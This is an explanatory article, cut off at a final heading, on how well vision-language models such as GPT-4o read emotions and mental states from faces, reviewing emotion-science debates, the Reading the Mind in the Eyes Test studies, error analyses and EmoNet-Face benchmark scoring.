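# Whether vision-language models can infer emotions and intentions from faces, gaze and posture

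## What is tested when a model reads a person from an image

Vision-language models (VLMs), such as OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, take images or video together with text and answer in text. A user can give one of them a photograph of a stranger, ask what the stranger feels or is about to do, and get a fluent reply. Researchers have tried to find out how far such replies rest on the face, gaze and posture, using both tests that psychologists wrote for people and new ones. The question matters in practice because the applications of automatic face reading include driver monitoring, pain assessment, teaching and lie detection, according to *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026).

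Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. Mental-state attribution is narrower, and means saying what another person feels, thinks, wants or intends on the basis of evidence. Each piece of evidence, such as a frown, a slumped back or a spoken sentence, is called a cue. A program that printed "sad" whenever it detected a turned-down mouth would be attributing mental states in a limited sense, but it would not count as having a theory of mind because it could not use the sadness to explain or predict behaviour.

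*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of the psychology of facial expression, separates action identification, which is describing how a face moves ("smiling"), from mental inference, which is naming the state behind the movement ("happy"). A VLM that reports lowered brows has identified an action, but it has inferred a mental state only if it also says that the person is angry.

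Emotions are passing states, intentions are what a person means to do, and beliefs are what a person takes to be true. The false-belief stories of developmental psychology test for mistaken beliefs. Character traits such as honesty or competence are supposed to last, and a still photograph is very poor evidence for them, but VLMs infer them anyway. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o pairs of computer-generated faces that earlier researchers had morphed to look more or less competent or trustworthy to people. The model reliably picked the face that people pick, and it did much the same with photographs of macaques. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same bias for competence, usually more strongly.

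Lehr and colleagues treat these choices as errors, because human judgements of character from faces have little or no basis in fact. The models are wrong here because they agree with people. Most emotion tests also score models on how well they agree with people.

### From pixels to a word

A tester might show a model a photograph of a woman sitting at a café table, some way from the camera. She is frowning, with her brows down and her lips pressed together. The tester asks what the woman is feeling and offers four words, "angry", "sad", "afraid" and "happy".

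Software first resizes the picture and cuts it into small squares called patches. One common open design cuts an image 336 pixels on a side into 14-pixel squares, which makes a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. A vision encoder, a neural network usually trained on captioned pictures, turns each patch into a list of numbers that also reflects the patches around it. A small connecting network then converts these lists into image tokens, which are in the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the image tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the prompt.

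The language model processes this sequence in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention determines how much each token draws on others, so the tokens of "what is she feeling" can take up information from the patches that contain her face. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and outputs a word. Trott's *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)* describes an experiment in which Zhi Zhang and colleagues blocked the attention links between image tokens and question tokens, layer by layer. Blocking the links in early layers hurt performance substantially. This is some evidence that early layers copy image information into the question tokens and later layers use the combined information to compose the answer.

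Errors can enter at several points along this path, beginning with the encoder, which may never register the frown. If the woman's face takes up a tenth of the picture's width, it is about 34 pixels across, less than the width of three patches, and her brows are a few pixels high. Many newer models accept larger images, so they can register smaller details, but they still have a limit. Trott reports that small open VLMs also had trouble with spatial relations. When they had to tell a mug on a table from a mug under it, the best scored 47.8 per cent, where guessing gives 25 and people score 100. One proposed reason is that captions seldom contain such prepositions, so an encoder can match pictures to captions without keeping track of where things are. The same reasoning plausibly applies to a lowered brow, since the caption "woman in a café" fits the picture with or without it. Trott warns,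 though, against assuming that results from small open models hold for the strongest ones.

Even if the encoder registers the brow, attention may give it almost no weight, and the later layers will then base their answer on the cup, the window and the pleasant afternoon light. Or the model may give the brow enough weight but mistake a squint against the sun for anger. Learned expectations can also override what the image shows. In another experiment that Trott describes, researchers altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by changing the number of rows on a chessboard, and asked five leading VLMs of the time to count. Accuracy averaged about 17.5 per cent, mostly because the models gave the usual number. Telling them to rely only on the image raised accuracy by about two points. A model that has learned to associate cafés with contentment could likewise describe a frowning person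 as content. The wrong answer alone wouldn't show whether the encoder, the attention weights or the interpretation was at fault.

The wording of the prompt is another source of error. Bhattacharyya and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition*, gave seven models from 2023 and 2024 the same pictures under different prompts. Listing the negative emotion words first lowered the scores of the open models but did not affect GPT-4o. Asking the models to adopt an optimistic or pessimistic persona made all of them worse. Removing the list of emotion words also lowered every model's accuracy. The models tended to mistake negative pictures for positive ones when given a list, but most tended toward the opposite mistake without it. A model's bias toward positive or negative judgements therefore depends partly on the prompt. The size of these effects has probably changed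 in newer models, but a score from a single prompt still reflects both the model and the prompt.

### What counts as a correct answer

If a model answers "angry" for a photograph of a person, that answer can be judged against three kinds of emotion, which can differ for the same photograph. Perceived emotion is what observers say the person shows. Felt emotion is what the person felt when the photograph was taken. Evoked emotion is what the photograph makes a viewer feel, such as pity or mild unease.

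Tests of the emotion an image evokes in viewers are the easiest to rule out as tests of reading a person. Bhattacharyya and Wang's benchmark is one such test, and part of it consists of abstract paintings with no people in them. A model can do well on that part without attributing a mental state to anyone pictured.

Perceived and felt emotion are harder to keep apart, because researchers have often written about one as if it were the other. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) attribute this confusion to the idea that an expression is a direct readout of an inner state. They distinguish how people produce expressions, how accurately observers infer emotion from them, and how observers respond to a face's appearance regardless of the emotion felt. In computer science, Georgiou and colleagues make a similar distinction. They use "facial expression recognition"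 only for judging the displayed expression, and "facial affect recognition" for inferring a state that nobody can observe directly, such as felt emotion or pain. The labels in the main expression recognition datasets come from annotators who looked at the face, so a model's accuracy on such a dataset is how often it agrees with those annotators, who do not always agree with each other.

Most experiments on emotion perception use photographs of people who were asked to pose an expression and, as Barrett and colleagues point out, were not feeling the emotion at the time. An answer can therefore be checked only against a convention about what an angry face, for example, looks like, and not against what the person felt. Posed expressions are also easier to read than natural ones. *Introducing the Naturalistic Expression Labeling Task (NELT)*, which presents a test built from uncontrolled footage,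 compares reading a posed expression to reading a "human emoticon" and describes natural expressions as more nuanced and ambiguous.

Observers can agree about a genuine expression and still be wrong about what the person felt. *Context Reconsidered* reproduces a press photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister at the 2008 U.S. Open. When the photograph is cropped to her face, she seems distressed. A VLM that labeled the cropped face as distressed would probably match most viewers, and its answer would be correct on a test of perceived emotion.

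Models could instead be scored against what people felt, which is usually measured by asking them. Barrett and colleagues note that people have to put the experience into words, that some cannot, and that some have emotions without noticing them. Bodily measures also depend on human judgement, since someone must first decide which bodily change counts as fear. Every available criterion involves such judgement, which is a reason for caution about any answer key. The keys are still not equivalent, because the woman's own report is a kind of evidence about her feelings that a stranger's guess does not provide.

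### Whether faces reveal emotions

A test of perceived emotion would also test felt emotion if faces reliably showed what people feel. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether they do. Basic emotion theory, to which the American psychologist Paul Ekman contributed most, holds that a small set of emotions (usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) each have a typical facial configuration that people everywhere can recognise. Ekman took photographs of such faces to New Guinea in 1964. *Mapping the passions*, a thesis by Cowen (2019), recounts that villagers heard a short story and picked the matching face out of three, choosing the expected one 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Americans also recognised the expressions that New Guineans posed, according to the literature review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*.

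Barrett and colleagues examined whether this picture justifies inferring anger from a scowl, their word for the lowered brows of the woman in the café. They require reliability (angry people usually scowl) and specificity (people who are not angry seldom do). Both must hold across studies and cultures, and the person must really be in the supposed state. The evidence for reliability is weak. A meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants found an average correlation of .31 between the predicted facial configuration and measures of the emotion. People made the predicted face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average, and in no more than 35 per cent for any of the six emotions. There is hardly any evidence on specificity, because most studies never reported how often the face appears without the emotion.

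The missing figure matters because an observer needs the probability of anger given a scowl, p(anger | scowl), which depends on how common anger is and how often people scowl for other reasons. Suppose the woman is angry in 500 out of 10,000 moments and scowls in 22 per cent of them, which gives 110 angry scowls. Suppose she also scowls in 5 per cent of the other 9,500 moments, from concentration or glare, which gives 475 more. A scowl then indicates anger 110 times out of 585, or 19 per cent of the time. If she scowls in only 1 per cent of the other moments, the figure rises to 54 per cent. The inputs other than the 22 per cent are invented, but they show that nobody can tell how strongly a scowl indicates anger without a measured rate of false alarms.

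Observers agree on what emotion a face shows far more than the face itself justifies. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 87 studies, nearly all of which used posed faces and a fixed list of words. People chose the expected emotion roughly 72 to 93 per cent of the time for faces from their own culture. Agreement falls when people supply their own words. In one study across six languages, participants linked 17 distinct facial configurations with happiness and five with anger. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study of a people in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that emotion perception is universal.

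The other side mainly replies that the critics tested the wrong theory. *Mapping the Passions*, a journal article written in response to Barrett and colleagues, argues that the six standard emotions capture at most 30 per cent of the systematic variation in what people report feeling and in the expressions they recognise. Sorting both feelings and faces into six categories therefore discards most of the variation, and the correlation between them comes out low even where the link is strong. For example, embarrassment involves a smile and awe often does not, so a researcher who classes every pleasant feeling as happiness and expects a smile will record failures in both cases. People also judge the same event differently. An insult that angers one person may amuse another, so a smile in response can accurately express what that person feels.

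Cowen also objects to free labelling. Someone can see that an apple is green and still call it "a fruit". If one observer sees a face as 55 per cent angry and 45 per cent sad and another sees the reverse, they nearly agree, but a single-word test records complete disagreement. Researchers have a similar dispute about fieldwork. Some repeat a story until participants in a remote community can explain the feeling in it, and they find that participants match faces to stories better. Others skip this step because they think it imposes a Western understanding, and they find that participants match them less well.

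The point about coarse categories is good, and it weakens any inference from a correlation of .31 to the conclusion that faces carry little information. But it doesn't show how much expressions reveal about experience, which the thesis leaves to future, larger studies. Cowen's richer maps of facial and bodily expression, with 28 varieties of emotion in 1,500 pictures, chart what observers recognise, so they too concern perceived emotion. Adding emotion categories does not by itself make the expressions within each category more consistent, either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, sorted into 13 emotion categories. Only the expressions for fear, happiness and surprise showed even moderate reliability and specificity. Basic emotion theorists now accept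 some role for context, though according to *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, a meta-analysis, they still treat the prototypical faces as signals of specific emotions.

If Barrett and colleagues are right, a model that labels 90 per cent of posed faces correctly has learned a convention that people share, and its score does not justify telling the woman in the café, or her employer, what she feels. If Cowen is right, there may well be something in her face to read, but a test with six emotion labels is a crude way to find out whether the model can read it. The model could lose marks for answering "embarrassed" when the answer key has only "happy". On either view, a high score on posed faces is good evidence that a model can identify the emotion people perceive in a face, but weak evidence that it can identify what the person feels.

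### Chance level, forced choice and human comparison

Most tests use forced choice, in which the model must pick one answer from a fixed list. This format is appealing because it is easy to score and has a clear chance level, the score that random guessing would get. Chance is 50 per cent with two faces, as in the trait experiments, 33 per cent with Ekman's three photographs, and 25 per cent with the four words in the café example.

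A model can beat chance on a test without having the ability being tested. On a test with equal numbers of pictures for each of the six basic emotions, a model that can only tell happy faces from the rest gets every happy face right and guesses among five words for the others. It scores about one third, double the nominal chance level of one sixth. The problem is worse with unbalanced datasets. Georgiou and colleagues note that neutral and happy faces predominate in most public collections. If 40 per cent of the pictures are happy, a program that always prints "happy" scores 40 per cent.

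Forced choice also affects how often answers agree. Barrett and colleagues cite experiments in which the available words led people to choose "fear" for a frowning face, and others in which people favoured words they had not yet used. A VLM that sees one picture per conversation cannot track which words it has already used, but it can rule out options within a single question. Letting test-takers answer in their own words avoids these problems, but someone then has to decide whether "annoyed" counts as "angry". A simpler safeguard is to vary the format and check whether the result holds. Lehr and colleagues showed each pair of faces in both orders, asked for the less competent face as well as the more competent one, and reran part of the experiment with rating scales.

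Comparing a model's score with human scores is more informative than only checking whether the model beats guessing. People scored 100 per cent on the pictures of mugs and tables, so the models did not fail because the task was impossible. The same models passed a similar task about colours, so the format was not the obstacle either. Few emotion tests have such clean controls.

When the answer key is a majority vote, a model can outscore the average person by predicting the most common answer, which is a real skill but a different one from understanding people more deeply. If 70 per cent of observers choose the key answer on every picture, the average person scores 70 per cent and a model that always predicts the majority answer scores 100. The result also depends on whose majority set the key. In the meta-analysis of 87 studies, agreement with the expected emotion dropped to between 58 and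 88 per cent when people judged faces from other cultures. Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed, gasping "fear" face as a threat, an answer that would be marked wrong on almost any test in use.

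## GPT-4o on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test

The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues introduced the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test in 1997 and revised it in 2001. It has 36 black-and-white photographs of the eye region, each with four words, such as "concerned", "panicked", "friendly" and "serious". The test-taker picks the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Guessing gets 9 of the 36 right on average. The normal range for people is 26 to 30, according to *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions From Visual and Textual Data*, a pilot study that gave the test to ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard.

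Kim, Kaduthodil and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)* that Baron-Cohen's team designed the test to be harder than earlier theory-of-mind tests, which suited small children and on which adults got nearly everything right. The team hid the mouth to remove the easiest cue, the smile, and replaced the six basic emotions with subtler states such as "reflective" and "scheming". These changes let the test detect differences among healthy adults, and researchers have since used it to study autism, schizophrenia, depression and Alzheimer's disease.

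The test also has flaws that matter for any comparison with a model. The photographs came from magazines, so nobody knows what the people in them were thinking. All the faces are white. Some of the words are difficult, and some play on stereotypes. "Flirtatious" is a correct answer only for women, and "defiant" only for men. The answer key is based on agreement among judges, and *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, an essay in The Transmitter by critics of the test, points out that the test's creators checked the answers on only eight people.

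Kim and colleagues built a successor, the multiracial version, to fix these faults. They gave professional actors of different races and ages a word to express, filmed them and cropped a frame at the peak of the expression. From 109 candidate items they kept 37, all in colour and with words that a ten-year-old can usually read. The correct answer is the word the actor was trying to convey, which is a firmer standard than a panel's guess about a magazine picture, though the expressions are still posed. Majority opinion still had some influence on the answer key, because the team checked that viewers' consensus matched each target word and favoured items that correlated with the old test. They also changed the correct answer of one item to make it fit better with the rest.

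### Upright and inverted eyes

Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, gave both tests to people and to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. They showed the photographs either upright or upside down. Turning a face upside down makes it harder for people to recognise the face or read its expression, even though its brightness, contrast and detail stay the same, so psychologists use inversion to separate face reading from the use of simpler properties of the picture.

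On the older test, the experimenters compared 51 people with 25 complete runs of GPT-4o in each orientation. On the multiracial test, they compared 400 people with 200 runs in each orientation, and each picture was seen upright by 200 people and inverted by the other 200. People saw upright and inverted pictures mixed together, and could not use a phone or tablet, which they might have turned round. GPT-4o saw only one orientation per run, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. People clicked on one of the four words, while GPT-4o replied in its own words and the experimenters matched the reply to an option, which can affect the score.

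GPT-4o beat people on upright eyes in both tests but did significantly worse than people on inverted ones. On the older test, Strachan and colleagues found that inversion lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points for people and more than 50 for GPT-4o. They report the effect as odds ratios of 1.99 for people and 11.67 for GPT-4o, meaning that inversion divided the ratio of right to wrong answers by those amounts.

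On the multiracial test, people still scored above chance when the eyes were inverted, but GPT-4o scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Scoring below chance requires a systematic preference for wrong words, so GPT-4o was still responding to something in the pictures.

Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o saw far more upright than inverted faces in training. They cite work on simpler image-recognition networks, in which training on inverted faces reverses the handicap. OpenAI's own documentation also lists rotated images as a known weakness of its models, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with faces. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) compared GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a third model with human norms on 51 tests. The models excelled only at straightforward object recognition and had deficits on tests of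 earlier stages of vision, such as grouping lines into shapes. A model can recognise upright eyes much as it recognises any familiar object, but recognising inverted eyes may depend more on those earlier stages.

The inversion result rules out the explanation that GPT-4o got its high upright scores from the answer options alone, either by choosing the most likely word or by recalling the answer that goes with a familiar set of words. The four options are the same whichever way up the picture is, so both strategies would have scored the same on inverted pictures.

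A second study found similar scores for upright faces. Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, tested GPT-4o in February 2025 and compared it with Kim's public data from 17,680 people on the older test and 9,295 on the newer, multiracial one. Without worked examples, GPT-4o averaged 89 per cent on the older test, about 32 pictures out of 36, against 71 per cent for people. On the multiracial test it averaged 81 per cent against 62. Showing it ten solved items first raised these scores by 2 and 4 points, but the gains were not significant. Akben and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o outperforms even the best human scorers. That claim needs more caution because their figures are inconsistent. Their percentile data put GPT-4o's 3rd-percentile run on the older test at 77 per cent, but their summary gives its worst run as 84. The large gap between the averages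 does not depend on those percentiles.

These results are all for GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Even the journal version of Strachan's study, published in August 2026, reports only on that model. Later models may well do better on inverted eyes, since developers can easily add rotated pictures to the training data, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

### White and non-white faces

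Strachan and colleagues also split the multiracial test by the race of the person pictured. GPT-4o was more accurate on White faces than on non-White ones, while their human participants showed no significant difference. GPT-4o's gap is unlikely to be because the White items are easier, since people in Kim's much larger sample did better on the non-European faces, by 4.2 percentage points among participants of European descent and by 7.2 points among the others.

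The abstract of the 2024 preprint prominently reports that GPT-4o read White eyes better than others. In the journal version, Strachan and colleagues (2026) keep the inversion result in the abstract but no longer mention race there. Authors often cut a secondary finding from an abstract without withdrawing it, so the change is only a reason to look for a replication. The one report of a different outcome is second-hand. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, *Evaluation of cross-ethnic emotion recognition capabilities in multimodal large language models* found that GPT-4o performed consistently across White, Black and Korean eyes. Whether GPT-4o has a racial disparity on this test is therefore unsettled.

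### The pattern of the errors

Two test-takers with the same score can make quite different mistakes. To compare the mistakes on the multiracial test, Strachan and colleagues first built confusion matrices, which are tables with a row for each of the 17 mental states in the photographs and a column for each of the 40 words a test-taker can choose. Each cell holds P(s′|s), the share of trials with state s on which the answer was s′. The cells off the diagonal show the errors.

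They then measured how far the errors pile up on a single wrong word. For each mental state they ranked the three wrong options from most to least popular, averaged the shares across states and fitted this curve:

P(x) = e^(−λx) / (e^(−λ) + e^(−2λ) + e^(−3λ)), for x = 1, 2, 3

Here x is the rank of the wrong option and λ is the concentration index. If λ is 0, every exponential equals 1 and each wrong word gets a third of the errors, as it would if errors were random. If λ is 1, the three exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, and dividing each by their sum gives the most common wrong word 67 per cent of the errors, the next 24 per cent and the last 9 per cent. GPT-4o's index was higher than people's in both orientations, and higher for upright than for inverted eyes. People's index did not differ significantly between orientations.

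Errors can be consistent without being informative. Suppose a test contains only angry and calm faces, in equal numbers, and a model gets every one wrong. If it answers "tired" every time, nobody can tell from its answers which kind of face it was shown. If it always answers "scared" for angry faces and "bored" for calm ones, anyone who knows this pattern can work out the correct answer each time. Each wrong answer then carries one bit of information, which is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities.

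The general formula for this quantity, called mutual information, is

I = Σ P(s) P(s′|s) log₂ [P(s′|s) / P(s′)]

with the sum running over all pairs of presented and reported states. Correct answers contribute to I as well, so Strachan and colleagues isolated the part due to errors. They computed I_flat, the information left when the correct answers stay as they are and the errors spread evenly over the wrong words. They also computed I_conc, the information if all the errors for each state fell on whichever wrong word best told the states apart. Their measure of information in errors is (I − I_flat) / (I_conc − I_flat), which runs from 0 to 1. In the example with two kinds of face, I_flat is 0 if both kinds share the same wrong options, and I_conc is 1 bit, so the model that always says "tired" scores 0 and the other model scores 1. GPT-4o's errors scored higher than people's both ways up,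 though inversion lowered its score.

Inversion also changed which mistakes GPT-4o made. People confused "threatening" with "angry" in both orientations. GPT-4o did too when the eyes were upright, but when they were inverted it systematically chose "scared", the error people made least often. Threatening and scared expressions are both negative and tense, but they call for opposite responses because a scared person is reacting to danger rather than posing it. Across the whole test, people made strongly similar errors with upright and inverted eyes, while GPT-4o's errors were only weakly similar.

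Strachan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o extracts information about mental states even when it answers wrongly, and that it processes faces differently from people. The second conclusion is only partly secure, because the 200 runs all come from one model, whereas the human answers to each picture come from 200 different people. One person who took the test 200 times, with no memory of earlier attempts, might also repeat the same mistakes. The researchers drew 500 groups of 200 people from Kim's data whose scores had the same average and spread as GPT-4o's, and the model's errors were still far more consistent. But people with equal scores can fail on different pictures, so the matching doesn't remove the problem. The change in GPT-4o's errors when faces are inverted is better evidence of a real difference, because people and the model are each compared with their own results on upright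 faces.

Because GPT-4o tends to repeat its errors, asking it the same question many times does little to improve accuracy. Akben and colleagues formed groups of 5 to 90 model runs, took the most common answer in each group, and did the same with people. On the multiracial test, accuracy rose with group size for people but not for GPT-4o. Human groups reached an estimated 96 per cent on that test and 99.8 per cent on the older one, compared with 92 and 96 per cent for GPT-4o.

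The answer keys largely guarantee this result, which the paper interprets as a case of the wisdom of crowds. Human agreement determined one key and was used to check the other, so a large group's most common answer will nearly always match them.

### Memorised pictures and refused answers

The older test has been in print for more than two decades and papers have cited it over 8,000 times, so its photographs and answers may well have been in GPT-4o's training data, a problem known as contamination. The model could then have recalled the answers instead of inferring them from the eyes. Inverting the photographs can't rule this out, because a model that had memorised an upright photograph might fail to recognise it upside down.

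This was one reason Strachan and colleagues added the multiracial test. They regard contamination as ruled out because the test appeared in a journal in April 2024, after the October 2023 date that OpenAI gives as the end of GPT-4o's training data. But some of the pictures could have reached a training set earlier, since Kim and colleagues posted a preprint about the test in 2022 and thousands of volunteers took it on a public website in 2020 and 2021. There would surely have been far fewer copies than of the old test.

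Memorisation probably explains little of GPT-4o's lead. If it had inflated the model's score on the famous older test, GPT-4o should have dropped much more than people did on the obscure new one. Akben and colleagues report that GPT-4o dropped 8 points and people dropped 9. The new test will be less useful for checking memorisation in later models, because Kim and colleagues have made it free and open, and newer training sets may well include it.

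GPT-4o sometimes declined to answer, with replies such as "I cannot tell what the emotion is from the eyes alone", which Strachan and colleagues recorded as missing. When every reply in a run was a refusal, they discarded the run and collected another. They discarded only a small number of runs, so the effect on accuracy is probably slight, but the published scores reflect only the pictures for which GPT-4o gave an answer. Human participants could not decline, because they had to click on one of the four words. Each run was a single conversation, so a refusal at the first picture may have made later refusals more likely, which would explain why some runs consisted entirely of refusals.

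A refusal and a wrong answer affect a user very differently. A model may decline to judge a stranger's mental state from the eyes because of a developer's rule or because it has too little evidence. Marking refusals as wrong would penalize caution, and excluding them would hide how often the model would decline in ordinary use. Reporting the refusal rate alongside the accuracy would avoid both problems.

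### What a high score means

GPT-4o's score is evidence of theory of mind only if the eyes test measures theory of mind, which Oakley, Brewer and colleagues (2016) doubted in *Theory of Mind Is Not Theory of Emotion*. Many autistic people have alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising one's own emotions, which could explain why autistic people often score low on the test. The test's supporters had taken these low scores as a sign of validity, because autistic people also have trouble with other theory-of-mind tests.

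To separate the effects of autism from those of alexithymia, Oakley and colleagues compared 19 autistic adults with a control group that had similar levels of alexithymia. The groups scored almost the same on the eyes test, 26.3 and 26.7 out of 36. When the researchers divided the same participants by alexithymia instead, those with severe alexithymia averaged 24.7 and the others 27.4. All participants also watched a 15-minute film of four people socialising and answered questions about why the characters acted as they did. The autistic group scored lower on these questions, 31.2 against 35.7 out of 45, and alexithymia made no significant difference. These results suggest that the eyes test measures emotion recognition, while the film test measures theory of mind.

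The study was small, and only about a third of each group had severe alexithymia. Oakley and colleagues also discuss a conceptual objection, that recognising an emotion could count as one way of inferring a mental state. They answer that either ability can be impaired without the other. Young people with conduct disorder tend to do badly on the eyes test and about average on other theory-of-mind tasks, and some people with dementia show the reverse.

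Baron-Cohen's team described the task as a fast, automatic matching of the picture, through memories of similar expressions, to a vocabulary of mental-state words, according to *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of such measures. A VLM that has learned which words accompany which faces could do that very well. But the test doesn't require it to use the answer to explain or predict behaviour, so even a perfect score would show only that it can attribute mental states and wouldn't test theory of mind.

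Other critics doubt that the test measures any single thing well. In a 2024 review, Higgins, Kaplan, Deschrijver and Ross found that 63 per cent of the studies using it offered no evidence of validity of any of six standard kinds. Murphy and Hall replied that the review had confused poor reporting with poor validity, and had given too much weight to the test's internal structure and too little to how scores relate to other measures. *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test …* (2025) is the reviewers' answer to both points. Murphy and Hall's first criticism is fair but limited, since a study that never checks the test's validity does not show whether the test is valid.

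The evidence on internal structure is harder to dismiss. If the 36 items measure one ability, or a few related ones, people's right and wrong answers should form a corresponding pattern. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, looked for such patterns in nine datasets of 558 to 9,267 people. Neither of the two models suggested by theory fitted any dataset well, and the researchers found no better model with several dimensions. Kim and colleagues showed that half of the original test correlates with half of the multiracial version at about .40, nearly as high as the correlation of about .44 between two halves of the same test. They present this as proof that the tests are interchangeable. If they are, doubts about what the original measures also apply to the multiracial version.

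Researchers still have practical reasons to use the test. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, a study of how people interpret ambiguous messages, lists several: it is the most common theory-of-mind test, healthy adults do not all reach the maximum score, and scores correlate at .49 with a test based on a short story. The study also acknowledges that eyes-test scores are strongly related to vocabulary. This complicates comparisons with a language model, which was trained on many thousands of uses of every word on the list. But vocabulary can't account for all of GPT-4o's lead. Strachan's human participants could look up definitions on the older test, and the lead was just as large in Akben and colleagues' data on the multiracial test, which uses simpler words.

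The list of four words also helps people a great deal. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a version of the test without the list, in which people said in their own words what the eyes expressed. Only about 40 per cent of their answers matched the correct answer even in whether it was positive or negative. GPT-4o was given the list when it scored 89 and 81 per cent.

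## Naming emotions in still faces and in video

In the eyes test, the test-taker picks one word out of four. People looking at a whole face can usually say more, for instance that someone seems very amused and slightly embarrassed, and a machine meant to respond to people's moods would need to give such graded answers. In *EmoNet-Face*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for these answers and concluded that VLMs were, on average, not reliably better than random guessing. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (October 2026) used the same pictures and human ratings and changed only how they asked the models for answers and how they read those answers. On the emotions that experts agree about most, all eleven models they tested then agreed with an expert better than a second expert did.

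The same doubt could apply to other poor results. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (April 2026), Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues reported that VLMs do worse than specialised classifiers at naming emotions in video. They blame the models' training data and how the models process video.

### Forty emotions and four experts

The benchmark, EmoNet-Face-HQ, consists of 2,500 close-up portraits that Schuhmann's team made with image generators. The team wrote prompts for people aged 20 to 80, from 14 ethnic backgrounds, who each appeared to feel a particular emotion. Four psychology experts rated every portrait on 40 categories, from 0 (absent) to 7 (as strong as possible). The categories come from the *Handbook of Emotions* and include states that most tests leave out, such as bitterness, fatigue and intoxication. Because the people in the portraits aren't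 real, the benchmark can only test perceived emotion, not felt emotion.

The experts often disagreed. For relief in one portrait, they gave ratings of 7, 0, 0 and 3. To measure agreement, Schuhmann and colleagues used quadratic-weighted kappa, which compares the actual disagreement between two raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

κ_w = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

D_observed is the average squared difference between the two raters' ratings of the same portrait. D_expected is the average squared difference across all pairings of one rater's ratings with the other's, regardless of portrait.

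Suppose two experts rate anger in four portraits. The first gives 0, 0, 0 and 6, and the second gives 0, 0, 2 and 4. The squared differences are 0, 0, 4 and 4, so their average, D_observed, is 2. Pairing each of the first expert's ratings with each of the second's gives 16 pairs with an average squared difference, D_expected, of 9.5. Kappa is therefore 1 − 2/9.5, or 0.79. A rater who gives every portrait a 0 matches the first expert on three of the four but gets a kappa of 0, because D_observed and D_expected are both 9. A rater who gives the third portrait a 6 and the rest a 0 gets a kappa of −0.33 with the first expert, which is worse than chance. Because the differences are squared, one large disagreement lowers kappa more than several small ones.

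Across all 40 categories, pairs of experts reached an average kappa of only 0.20. Agreement was good for elation and amusement, but slightly below chance for interest. Schuhmann and colleagues think the experts disagreed because the faces were ambiguous, not because the raters were careless. Either way, a benchmark can't show much about how well a model recognizes interest if experts don't agree on which faces show it.

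Before scoring any model, Hallmen and colleagues therefore chose to concentrate on the five categories with the most reliable ratings: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude. Agreement between two experts on these categories is 0.468. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since fear narrowly missed it, but the team also reports results for all 40 categories.

### The demand for exactly 25 emotions

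Schuhmann and colleagues had each VLM list emotions and rate each one, and a program extracted the ratings from the text. Any emotion missing from the list counted as 0. One of their two prompts gave no worked examples and required exactly 25 emotions, none rated 0. If a reply listed a different number of emotions, the program discarded it and queried the model again, up to 20 times.

The experts marked about eight emotions per portrait on average. A model that detected the same eight still had to report 17 more that it had not detected, and the scoring compared each of these with the experts' rating of zero.

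The other prompt included worked examples and didn't fix the number of emotions to name. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered both prompts, and Hallmen and colleagues rescored its published answers on the five reliable categories. It scored −0.001 when it had to name 25 emotions, and 0.432 when it could choose how many to name and named about five. The model and the portraits were the same, so the prompt must account for the difference. But the prompts also differed in their examples and output format, so the requirement to name 25 emotions may not explain all of it.

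The results for the other models fit this explanation fairly well. Of the ten VLM runs that Schuhmann's team published, four scored between 0.385 and 0.527, and the other six scored within 0.01 of zero. Because the results split so sharply, "no better than guessing on average" describes them poorly. Five of the six runs near zero named 25 emotions for nearly every face. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored 0.000, although it did not have to name 25, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.527 under the strict prompt, where it still varied the length of its lists.

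The way Schuhmann's team built its own specialised network, Empathic-Insight-Face, is further evidence against the original verdict. The team trained it on about 203,000 generated portraits that Gemini models had labelled when prompted for the five most salient emotions. According to the paper's appendix, the smaller version was trained on those labels alone. It scores 0.555 on the five reliable categories, well above the agreement between two experts. A network could hardly learn to agree with experts from labels unrelated to the faces. For rarer emotions, however, the team helped Gemini with hints about which emotion a portrait was supposed to show.

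### Scoring by the probability of "yes"

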